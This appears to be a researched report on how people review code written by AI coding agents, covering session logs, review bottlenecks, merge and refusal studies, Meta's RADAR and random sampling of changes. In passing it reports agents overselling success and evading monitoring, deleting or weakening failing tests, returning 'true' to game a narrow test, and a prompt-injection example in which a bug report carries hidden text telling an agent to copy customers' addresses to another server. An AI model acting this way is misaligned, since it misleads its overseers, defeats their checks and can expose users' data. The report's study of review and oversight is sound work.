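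About two fifths of the code that agents write never appears in the diff of a commit. Much of this code is useless to a reviewer, but it can include an approach that the programmer rejected for good reason. The logs also contain the programmer's objections. In half of all turns in Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues also cite Transluce's analysis of their data, in which agents oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in 1.9%.

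In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. An automatic scanner found that such commits introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. The agents may have worked on different kinds of project, which could explain part of the difference.

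The survival figure comes from volunteers who use a new tool, and 16% of the sessions are from Entire's own repository. In the first release of the data, which covered 205 repositories, the figure was only 44.3%. The survival figure is also probably too high, because Entire saves a log permanently only when somebody commits, so the data omit sessions in which the user discarded everything the agent wrote.

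This gap also affects reviewers. An agent that deletes a database and commits nothing leaves no commit to attach its log to, even though somebody would urgently want to examine that run. With Entire, users can attach such a session to their latest commit by hand, but they have to know that the session is worth keeping.

### Noise, storage and leaked secrets

Programmers disagree about whether logs belong with the code. In March 2026, mandel_x asked the forum Hacker News, *If AI writes code, should the session be part of the commit?*, and received 388 comments. One user, 827a, objected that logs contain too much noise and too many failed attempts and red herrings, and preferred to keep the first prompt and perhaps a summary. Another, jedberg, commits a description of the project and the agent's plan along with the code. A third, danenania, had found that such plans are often out of date by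 the time the code is finished.

The experiment partly supports 827a, because reviewers did better with selected parts of the log than with all of it. But 98.6% of the questions in the maps cited a tool call or its result, which a plan doesn't contain and a summary may leave out. A team can shorten a full log later but can't recover the missing details from a summary.

Full logs take up space. Coding runs in the study by Jyu and colleagues averaged 3 million characters, so 10,000 of them would fill about 30 gigabytes before compression. Notes can also become a bottleneck. Git AI warns that updates can interfere with each other when hundreds of developers write notes to the same repository, and it recommends its hosted store for large teams.

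A more serious problem is that a log records whatever the agent read. If the shop's agent opens a settings file to find the shipping threshold, and that file also contains the database password, the password will be in the log even though it isn't in the diff. ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026) reports that developers are publishing their coding assistants' folders on GitHub, with conversation history and secrets inside. These leaks add to the many secrets that programmers already leak in code. *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new ones in public commits, and finds that developers who write commits with Claude Code leak them at twice the usual rate.

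Entire removes suspected secrets before it saves a log, but describes this as "a safety net rather than a guarantee". The filters can miss short passwords and don't scan images, so a screenshot of a customer's record would remain in the log. The filter for personal data is off by default. Anyone who can read the repository can read its logs, so the logs of a public repository are public too. Before releasing SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues used additional software to remove personal data and passwords from the logs.

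Luo and colleagues advise companies to restrict access to logs as they do access to code, and to scan each log for secrets before anyone analyses or shares it. Maps and summaries need the same treatment because they can repeat the log's contents. A public project can keep its logs in a private repository, which Entire supports, but then outside contributors who review its code can't consult them.

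## How closely do people review agents' pull requests in practice?

A diff or a linked log helps only if somebody has time to read it. Agents let programmers open many more pull requests, but few people know a given piece of code well enough to review changes to it.

### More code and longer waits

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) measures how coding agents change the work of software companies, using data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks what engineering teams do. The November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The 445 million recorded events include GitHub activity, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a work-tracking program.

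The firms adopted agents at different times, which let Chen and Stratton separate the effect of agents from general trends. Economists call this method staggered difference-in-differences. For example, one firm might adopt agents in March, and its average wait for approval might then rise from 20 hours to 32. At a firm that doesn't adopt them until September, the wait might rise from 20 hours to 22 over the same months. Two of the first firm's 12 extra hours probably have nothing to do with agents, so the estimated effect is 10 hours. This assumes that without agents, waits at both firms would have changed by the same amount. The estimate would be too high if firms tended to adopt agents just before large projects that would have slowed review anyway.

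Woodruff lists these changes after a firm adopts agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks in Jira | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait until a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |

Firms wrote far more code but finished only somewhat more tasks. Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to a bottleneck in code review. The August version of their paper, which covered 718 firms, also reports that a larger share of changes needed revision after review.

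Chen and Stratton also estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Review labour grew about as fast as the amount of code, but by only about 6% per pull request (1.434 ÷ 1.357 = 1.06), far less than the 58.5% increase in active review time. This arithmetic is rough because it combines separate estimates, but much of the extra time is probably waiting between rounds of comments rather than closer reading.

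The results still contradict the common fear that most teams respond to the growing volume of code by approving changes as a formality. Woodruff had made that claim the day before reading the paper, and then withdrew it. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff cautions that firms that pay for this kind of tracking may be more disciplined than others, and that bug reports in Jira are a poor measure of serious failures, on which the paper has no data.

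Hiring more reviewers would help only slowly, because the reviewer already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews. In a simulation by Chen and Stratton, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays at its current pace, but rises 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff worries that such a figure will tempt companies to make review look faster without anyone understanding the changes.

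Jellyfish sells the software that produced the data, so its account deserves some scepticism. In a post about an early version of the paper, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, it wrote that pull requests were moving through faster, citing its own data and customers. The later versions found that review had slowed down. According to the paper, Jellyfish checked the manuscript only for confidential information.

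Other economists have found a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, report that AI's gains shrink between writing code and releasing software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and values well below 1 mean that each is of limited use without the other. In a standard model with equal weights, where A is AI's effort and H is human effort, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

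output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21%, and no increase in A alone can raise it by more than 26%. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but the example shows how a fixed amount of human work, such as review, can limit the whole process.

A company can also relieve the bottleneck by having people review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. According to Newman and colleagues' summary, reviewers' workload grew in step, and AI review largely replaced human review. The case shows what can happen when a company sets a target for merges, but it is only one company, and the typical firm in Chen and Stratton's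 data responded differently.

### Who reviews agents' changes on GitHub

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars (a star is a user's bookmark). The pull requests date mostly from the first half of 2025 and are the same collection that Pham and Ghaleb used. Only 38.6% of them had a recorded review, and a person took part in 15.9%.

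For a fairer comparison, Duma and colleagues then looked only at repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people. They counted 9,616 by agents and 5,574 by people.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI (share of those reviewed) | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Reviewed only by people (share of those reviewed) | 8.1% | 25.2% |
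| Reviewed by both (share of those reviewed) | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| A person took part (share of all) | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In these repositories, people took part about equally often whether a person or an agent had written the code. The figures for the other repositories are much lower. By subtraction, those repositories had 23,980 pull requests by agents, about 26% of which had a recorded review. How closely people review agents' work therefore seems to depend heavily on the project.

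On agents' pull requests, 25.9% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Someone who writes an instruction may have read the code carefully or may only be passing on an error message. Most of the remaining comments were classed as human review, which includes technical criticism as well as "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"). Duma and colleagues tried to separate the two but found the boundary too unstable. The number of human comments is therefore a poor guide to how much of the code people read.

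Someone may have reviewed a pull request without leaving a comment. Suppose Ana Ruiz reads the changed line and the new test in the pull request for free shipping, then merges it. GitHub records the merge but no comment, so Duma and colleagues would count the change as unreviewed. She may also have read the diff on her own computer before the agent opened the pull request. This is probably common, because many agents' pull requests come from the account of a developer who often works in the repository (Farrag, *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, 2026).

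In these cases, the person who looked at the pull request had also set the task. In Raida and Hou's July 2026 study of 25,264 pull requests, the same person usually did both the reviewing and the committing. A second reader could catch a mistake in the request itself, such as Ruiz forgetting to mention the invoice. GitHub's records can show whether a second person commented, but not how carefully the first person read the pull request.

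### Merges and refusals

Projects merge most of the pull requests that agents submit. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, took closed pull requests by agents in repositories with at least 500 stars and removed those that only bots had reviewed. Projects had merged 6,179 of the remaining 9,799, or 63%. The merge rate was 54% for Devin, 59% for Copilot, 61% for Claude Code and 71% for both Codex and Cursor.

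These rates depend as much on the sample as on the agent. An earlier study by Watanabe and others (2025) found that projects merged 83.8% of pull requests created with Claude Code and 91.0% of those created by people. According to Farrag's review of the research, both sets of pull requests came from the same authors and projects, so the study compared agents' work with that of developers the projects already knew. Farrag also cites studies in which projects merged larger changes less often and more popular repositories merged fewer pull requests from agents. These rates come mostly from 2025 agents, and newer models may do better.

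A refusal often says little about the code. Peralta and colleagues read 353 refused pull requests to find out why projects had turned them down:

| Reason | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's work was faulty | 35.7% | Failed tests, a reviewer writes that the change doesn't work |
| Something else in the process | 31.2% | Duplicate, replaced by another change, no activity, opened as a trial |
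| No visible reason | 33.1% | Closed without a comment |

The mix of reasons for refusing pull requests varied between agents, which merge rates alone don't show. Faulty work accounted for 48% of refused pull requests from Codex but only 24% of those from Devin, although projects refused Devin's more often.

Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests. In 79.1% they found no feedback that led to a revision and no commits by a reviewer. In 7.7% the agent revised its work after feedback, in another 7.7% a reviewer added commits, and the rest were unclear. Reviewers who stepped in mostly dealt with missing tests, CI settings or the project's conventions. Such involvement also varied by agent, occurring in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but only one of Codex's 167.

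Reviewers merged most changes as submitted, whereas maintainers in METR's study would have refused about half of the fixes that had passed the tests. Ordinary reviewers may be less strict than maintainers who know they are taking part in a study. The developers who ran the agents may also have discarded or corrected poor work before anybody else saw it. GitHub's records can't separate the two explanations, because they begin when the pull request opens.

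Some comments show that the reviewer looked beyond the diff. Farrag found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named an existing function, file or other item that the agent had not changed. In one case, an agent was writing documentation, and a reviewer told it about a more common function in a file outside the pull request. A comment like this would have caught the shop's bug, since `invoice.py` was outside the diff. Farrag's program misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. The odds of such a comment rose by about 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, and people's pull requests showed a similar pattern.

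Light review is less worrying if merged changes rarely cause trouble later. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests by five agents and by comparable human contributors for 90 days after merging. Projects reverted Codex's changes half as often as people's and Devin's 1.3 times as often. No agent's code required more maintenance per line than people's code did. This is good evidence that agents' code doesn't generally fail soon after a merge. But people may give agents easier tasks, and a project reverts a change only if somebody notices a problem. The shop's bug, which affects only orders of exactly €50, could easily go unnoticed for 90 days.

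### What reviewers at Microsoft report

GitHub records show what reviewers did but not why. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. The team mostly chose interviewees with heavy review loads and drew the survey sample at random from people who had recently commented on code. About 9% of those they contacted gave usable answers. Many questions went to only part of the sample, often around 300 people.

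Of the reviewers asked, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools had already dealt with small errors. Others had little choice because they no longer had time to read every line. More than half (56%) said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. This is partly because authors discuss designs with reviewers less often beforehand, since an agent can quickly build a design to try out.

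The survey also asked which difficulties had become more or less common since AI began writing code:

| Difficulty | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain the change | 49% | 26% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
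| The description lacked context | 20% | 47% |

Pull request descriptions had improved, but authors had become less able to explain their changes. A reviewer could once take a clear description as a sign that the author understood the code, but an agent can now write the description too. One interviewee said work by a trusted colleague now needs the same scrutiny as an intern's. Another described an agent's fix that solved one problem but would have broken how nearly everyone views their email. The team noticed this only after accepting the fix.

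Of the reviewers asked, 56% found review more draining than before, and 62% said it felt less like a chance to mentor the author. Interviewees also described pressure from authors and managers. "They want an approval, they don't want a review," one said. The interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments and repeated mistakes, but survey respondents said both had become less common. People with the heaviest review loads may see more of these problems.

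### Does AI review help people keep up?

Keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Most respondents (82%) had used AI to review code. They mostly used it to understand a change or discuss possible comments, and many selected or edited its comments before posting them. Among respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster.

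Even so, Newman and colleagues found that respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not (effect size 0.16). None of the four measures of use and exposure they tested was associated with less difficulty.

People with the most work also have the most reason to try AI review, so this doesn't show that AI review is useless. Suppose a reviewer with 30 pull requests a week rates the difficulty at 8 out of 10, and AI lowers it to 7. A colleague with 10 pull requests a week doesn't use AI and rates the difficulty at 4. A survey would show the AI user having more difficulty (7 against 4), even though AI made that person's reviewing easier. Interviewees said the heavy workload came first, and one had written a review agent because so many changes were arriving.

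The correlation does suggest that AI review doesn't make the volume easy to handle. If it did, its users would report little difficulty even when they were busy. To measure the effect, a company could give a new review tool to randomly chosen teams first and compare their waiting times and missed errors with those of the other teams.

Among respondents, 54% said that at least half the time they saw AI comments miss important issues, and 46% said that at least half the time they worried they had relied on AI too much and reviewed too little themselves. Reviewers also have to check the AI's comments, which is more work when many are trivial.

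Newman and colleagues then asked which changes in working practice had helped most. Respondents could name two.

| Practice | Had used it or seen it used | In their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the purpose and main decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
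| A change must be ready before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| The company offers training or sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| The team discusses its review culture | 22% | 3% |

The most popular practices move work from the reviewer back to the pull request's author. An author can run an AI review, fix the problems it finds and learn what the agent did before asking a colleague to review. One engineering manager required this and then reran the same AI review to check whether authors had done it.

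These are respondents' opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether the practices made reviews faster or reduced missed errors. The ranking also favours common practices. Training ranked low, but only 12% of respondents had encountered it and 10% put it in their top two, so it may deserve a higher place.

### Who bears the cost in open-source projects

A company pays both the author and the reviewer, and can schedule more time for review. In an open-source project, a stranger can submit a change that an agent wrote in a few minutes, and a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to judge whether it is good. One reviewer quoted in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) called it unfair "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

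The paper apparently draws on the same survey of 239 practitioners as *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Not all of them maintain open-source projects. Of those surveyed, 77.8% had seen more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 25.9% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

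To measure how much reviewers rely on the author, Rahman and colleagues asked respondents whether they would accept a change without further explanation if it had passed CI. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Generated by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
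| Rewrite that should not change behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Better performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop was for rewrites that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged. This is reasonable, because passing CI shows only that the tested behaviour stayed the same, and reviewers have to trust the author about the rest. For security-sensitive code, few respondents would have gone without an explanation, whoever wrote the code. The question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation, which may have made the differences larger.

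Maintainers have responded mainly by asking more of contributors before they start a review. Among respondents, 66.5% wait for AI-written changes to pass CI or other tests, and 56.9% want a clear description. The most common reason for putting off a review was a vague, generic description (64.9%), followed by very large changes and missing tests (51.0% each). Some respondents send a short standard reply instead of detailed comments when a change looks like unedited AI output, and others want to limit how many AI-written pull requests one person can have open.

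When a newcomer's contribution looks like a drive-by submission of unedited AI output, 55.6% of respondents ask the contributor to show that they understand the change, and only 12.6% close it. Respondents judged newcomers mostly by how they behaved during the review. A professional reply to feedback mattered a lot to 82.4%, but an active GitHub profile did to only 23.4%. A contributor who relies on an agent without understanding the change will find it harder to explain the shop's shipping rule in a discussion than to supply a tidy description.

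Some projects have turned these expectations into written rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories. Of these policies, 78% allow contributions made with AI, 74% require a person to be involved, and 51% require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Even when a contributor discloses AI use, the maintainer still has to find out whether the contributor tested and understood the change.

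The extra hurdles may also keep out people who would have become useful contributors. Afroz and others studied 294 repositories and found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than they estimated it would otherwise have been. Some of those contributors probably submitted careless AI output, but others may have written good changes that a tired maintainer never read.

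## Which changes can go through without a person reading them?

When agents write more than people can read, some teams merge part of the work unread. Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* describes an optional setting under which Claude tries to merge pull requests itself. In *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, Smith (2026) reports that the company released a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, in November 2026. Security bodies, open-source projects and software companies disagree about whether such tools may replace a human reader.

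### Rules that require review and a rule that forbids it

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, says in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that a developer must review, understand and approve every AI-assisted change, and that an AI's approval is no substitute. It also recommends recording who approved each change and which model helped write it.

Agents' changes can contain faults that are easy to miss. Agents often edit files unrelated to the task, such as CI settings, and reviewers overlook these edits because they are looking for the requested change. Agents also delete or weaken failing tests. An outsider can also plant instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a bug report about an online shop's checkout could contain hidden text telling the agent to copy customers' addresses to another server.

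These are good reasons for careful review, but not all of them are reasons for a person to do it. Human reviewers can miss unrelated edits, and OWASP itself recommends automatic checks that flag unexpected file changes and deleted tests.

Debian, a volunteer project that maintains an operating system, voted in August 2026 on its policy for AI-written contributions. The eight proposals ranged from a ban to acceptance with few conditions. Voters ranked the options, and the winner had to beat each rival in a head-to-head count. "Responsible Use of Generative AI" won, beating the ban by 287 votes to 115 and its closest rival by 203 to 148, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026).

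Debian's resolution is less strict than Newman and colleagues suggest when they list Debian beside OWASP as requiring human review of all pull requests. It says that contributors should understand, review and test what an AI has written, and that blind acceptance is inconsistent with Debian's practices. The contributor who ran the agent can do this review, so the resolution doesn't require a second reader. It encourages contributors to disclose their use of AI but doesn't require them to.

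Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* objects that Debian relies on review, which breaks down as the volume of code grows. It cites an analysis of more than 300 repositories by the company OX Security, in which AI-written code was no worse per line than people's code, but there was too much of it. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, review mostly slowed down instead of disappearing. Debian's review may be more likely to break down, because Debian can't assign its volunteers more hours for it.

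The AI team at StrongDM, a company that makes security software, was founded in July 2025 and has two rules: people must not write the code, and it "must not be reviewed by humans". Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) notes that the programmer Dan Shapiro calls this level of automation the "Dark Factory", after factories that need no lights because only robots work there.

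The ban on writing code by hand began as an experiment, according to McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, had noticed that models from late 2024 onwards could work for a long time without their errors piling up. But the agents soon took shortcuts, such as code that simply returned "true" to satisfy a narrow test. The team therefore moved much of its checking out of the agents' reach. It describes what a user should be able to do in "scenarios", often stored outside the codebase, and a language model judges whether each run through a scenario would satisfy the user. The team's measure of quality is

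satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs

In the online shop, a scenario might have a customer order goods for exactly €50 and pay exactly €50. Running it would have exposed the shipping charge on the invoice without anyone reading code. But an average can hide such a fault. If the shop ran 20 scenarios 50 times each, and this one always failed while the others always passed, satisfaction would still be 95%. To notice the fault, the team would have to look at the result for each scenario.

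StrongDM also built copies of outside services that its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. But if a copy behaves differently from the original, the software may pass every scenario and still fail in use. McCarthy explains how a team can work without reading code but gives no figures for faults or incidents, so readers can't judge from this account how good the resulting software is.

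### How Meta sorts changes by risk

Between these extremes, a company can focus its reviewers' time on the changes most likely to do harm. Meta does this with a system called RADAR, which *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

Meta built it because code was arriving faster than people could review it. In one year, the number of significant lines in each change that people merged rose by 105.9%. Changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of that rise to agents. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code (2.06 × 1.51 = 3.1). Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

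RADAR first checks who or what made the change:

| Author of the change | Conditions | Risk threshold | Does an AI review each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed rules, for example to reorganise imports | Meta has approved the program | None | No |
| Program that uses a language model to write the edits | Meta has vetted the program's set-up | Usually P20 | Yes |
| RACER, Meta's coding agent, following a prepared prompt | The prompt has a clean record and stays within a daily limit | P50 for trusted prompts, otherwise P20 | Yes |
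| Person | Suitable role and experience, and a place on an on-call rota | P5 by default | Yes |

RACER's prepared prompts, called runbooks, cover well-defined jobs such as removing unused code. A runbook's changes can go through without a person reading them only if it has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days. People must also have rejected or reverted few of its changes, and it must have enough merged changes to judge its record. Daily limits range from 10 to 2,000 changes. Meta blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas, and excludes those with words such as "test" in their names so that agents don't alter tests unsupervised.

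Changes to some code can't go through without a person reading them, whoever makes them. This includes open-source code, code subject to the US law on financial reporting, and anything that needs an additional review. For changes made by people, RADAR also checks for forbidden phrases and file types, and requires acceptable CI results.

The thresholds in the table refer to the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model that predicts how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. ("Diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change.) At P5, only the 5% of changes with the lowest scores qualify. At P20 the lowest 20% qualify, and at P50 the lowest half. Departments can set their own thresholds, and one has in effect switched off the score for bots' changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

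That reviewer is a language model that reads the code and sorts each edit into safe or risky categories. Safe edits include formatting, comments, new tests, extra logging, removing unused code and reorganising code without changing its behaviour. Warning signs include bugs, slow code, security holes, large structural changes and a high estimated review effort. A change can skip human review only if the model classifies every edit as safe and rates its confidence at 8 or more out of 10. Any warning sign sends the change to a person.

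The shop's fix would probably go to a person for review too, because changing `>` to `>=` alters what customers pay. But that person would see the same short diff as before, with nothing about the forgotten invoice.

Changes that pass go through a final set of automatic checks with fixed rules. A bot's change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it. When a person wrote the change, RADAR applies two levels of approval. At the first level, the author may merge immediately and a colleague reviews the change afterwards. At the second, the change also meets stricter criteria and nobody has to review it. Meta releases new code gradually and watches for problems, which gives it another chance to catch a bad change. Smaller companies may not have this safeguard.

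### What RADAR's low incident rate shows

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and has handled up to 25,000 in a day. The changes it merged were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

Much of this difference would exist even if the AI reviewer were useless, because RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose people review 10,000 changes and 50 of them go on to cause an incident:

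| | Changes | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest tenth | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| All others | 9,000 | 20 | 0.2% |

If Meta labeled the other 9,000 changes "automatic" and did nothing else, they would have less than a tenth of the incident rate of the rest. There would still be 50 incidents in total. RADAR is far more selective, since it also excludes sensitive code and runbooks with a recent incident, so one would expect a very low rate.

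The published rates are also calculated from all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't merge. If every reversal and incident came from a change that RADAR merged, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high. The reversal rate would still be roughly half the normal rate, and the incident rate roughly a thirtieth.

According to a footnote in the paper, experts at Meta examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This evidence more directly addresses the right question, whether people would have done better on the same changes, although Meta's own staff made the judgement with hindsight. Meta could get a firmer answer by sending a random half of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers and counting how many they stop.

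Meta later relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50. Adams and colleagues write that safety didn't suffer, but they give only overall rates, not separate rates for before and after, so readers can't check this. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% cut would bring the time to zero. They may mean that changes with human review took over 330% longer. The median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower.

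RADAR may also leave Meta's programmers knowing less about one another's code, because they learn about it by reviewing it. Incident rates don't measure this loss, which Adams and colleagues expect to matter more if automation spreads beyond routine changes.

### OpenAI's million lines of agent-written code

RADAR mostly handles routine changes to code that people know. A team at OpenAI let agents write an entire product, including its tests and documentation, and made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that the repository grew from empty in late August 2025 to about a million lines five months later. By then, three engineers, later seven, had directed Codex through roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product, and some outsiders are testing it.

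Reading all this code once, at ten seconds per line, would take about 2,800 hours. Three engineers work slightly less than that in five months, so the original team couldn't have read everything even if it had done nothing else.

Agents did most of the reviewing instead. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents for reviews and revises the code until they all approve it. The engineers focused on rules that a program can enforce. For example, each part of the product has fixed layers, from data types at the bottom to the user interface at the top, and automatic checks reject code that depends on a layer it shouldn't use. Other checks limit the size of files and enforce consistent names. Their error messages include instructions for fixing the problem, which the agent follows.

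This kind of rule could have prevented the shop's bug. One of OpenAI's principles is to use shared code instead of writing the same function again. If the shop had a single function for free shipping, and a check rejected any other comparison with the €50 threshold, the cart and the invoice couldn't have differed on free shipping. But somebody has to think of the rule, and it prevents only the faults it covers.

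Given a bug report, Codex can record a video of the bug, fix the code, use the application to test the fix and record a second video. Two short videos are much quicker to review than a diff, and they show how the application actually behaves. But the agent chooses what to film, as it does with screenshots, so videos of the shop's cart would not show the invoice.

The agents also copied poor patterns already in the code. At first, the engineers spent all day every Friday cleaning these up. Later, they wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents regularly search for violations and propose fixes. A person can review most of these fixes in under a minute.

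Lopopolo argues that when agents work much faster than people can follow, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", so pull requests face few obstacles to merging. Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible in a team that produces less code. The type of fault also matters, because a leaked customer list is much harder to correct than an ugly menu in an internal product.

The team doesn't yet know whether the structure of such a product will hold up over years, where human judgement helps most, or how the approach will change as models improve. Lopopolo also warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment in tools and checks. The post gives no rates for bugs or failures, and OpenAI sells the agent that wrote the code. The post is good evidence that a small team can build a working product this way, but it doesn't show whether the product is more or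 less reliable than one whose code people reviewed.

### Where the Claude Code team still reads by hand

Anthropic's Claude Code team also relies heavily on agents, but it still requires human review for the most important parts of the product. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar explain in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) that every change to these parts needs manual review and approval from a code owner. One such part is the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model. An AI reviewer checks every pull request, and it is the only reviewer for some changes to the outer layers of the product.

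The team took more than six months to get this far. At first, people reviewed everything, which let the team compare their findings with the AI's. Once the AI reviewer was catching all the issues in certain files, the team stopped requiring human review of those files. After an incident, the team adds the pull request that caused it to a set of test cases that any later version of the AI reviewer has to catch.

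This is more careful than dropping human review all at once, because the team has evidence about each part of the code. But "all the issues" includes only those that somebody noticed. Once people stop reading changes to a file, the team can't compare the AI reviewer's comments with a person's, and it learns of the AI's mistakes only when something goes wrong. Many reviewers in Newman and colleagues' survey found that AI comments often miss important issues, so a team has reason to keep reading some of the changes that no longer require human review.

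### How many changes a random check needs

A team can estimate how many bad changes get through by reading a random sample. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 changes and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of all the changes were bad, this would happen only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049), so the team can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. In general, after n good changes and no bad ones, the 95% upper limit on the rate of bad changes is about 3 ÷ n.

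The work grows quickly for rarer faults. The table assumes 20 minutes per change:

| Share of bad changes | Readings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10,000 hours |

A thousand hours is 25 weeks of full-time work. The required sample size barely depends on the number of changes, so random checks suit large companies best. A team that merges 400 changes a month would have to read most of them to show that fewer than 1% are bad. If RADAR approves its usual 60% on a day with 25,000 changes, 15,000 need no human review, and a sample of 300 is 2% of those. But a 1% limit on bad changes still allows up to 150 that day.

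These numbers hold only if the reader recognises every bad change. If the reader notices only half of them, the limit after 300 good results is 2%, not 1%. Half is realistic, judging by how many wrong results participants caught in Microsoft's controlled study. Finding one bad change in 300 also raises the limit, from 1% to about 1.6%.

The sample also has to cover each source of changes. Suppose 1% of all changes come from one runbook, and a tenth of those have a fault. That is one change in 1,000, so a random sample of 300 from the whole company would miss the fault 74% of the time. Reading 30 changes from that runbook alone would find it 96% of the time. When a team switches to a new model, the old sample provides little evidence about the new model's changes, so reviewers have to read a new sample.

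### Faults that random checks miss

Reading a random sample of changes is a poor way to catch rare, severe faults. If one in 10,000 unread changes exposed customers' data, a team merging 15,000 unread changes a day would cause one or two leaks daily, and reviewers would need to read about 30,000 changes to have a good chance of finding one. If they read the sample after the merge, they would also find the leak too late. Random checks work best for faults that are fairly common and that the team can undo.

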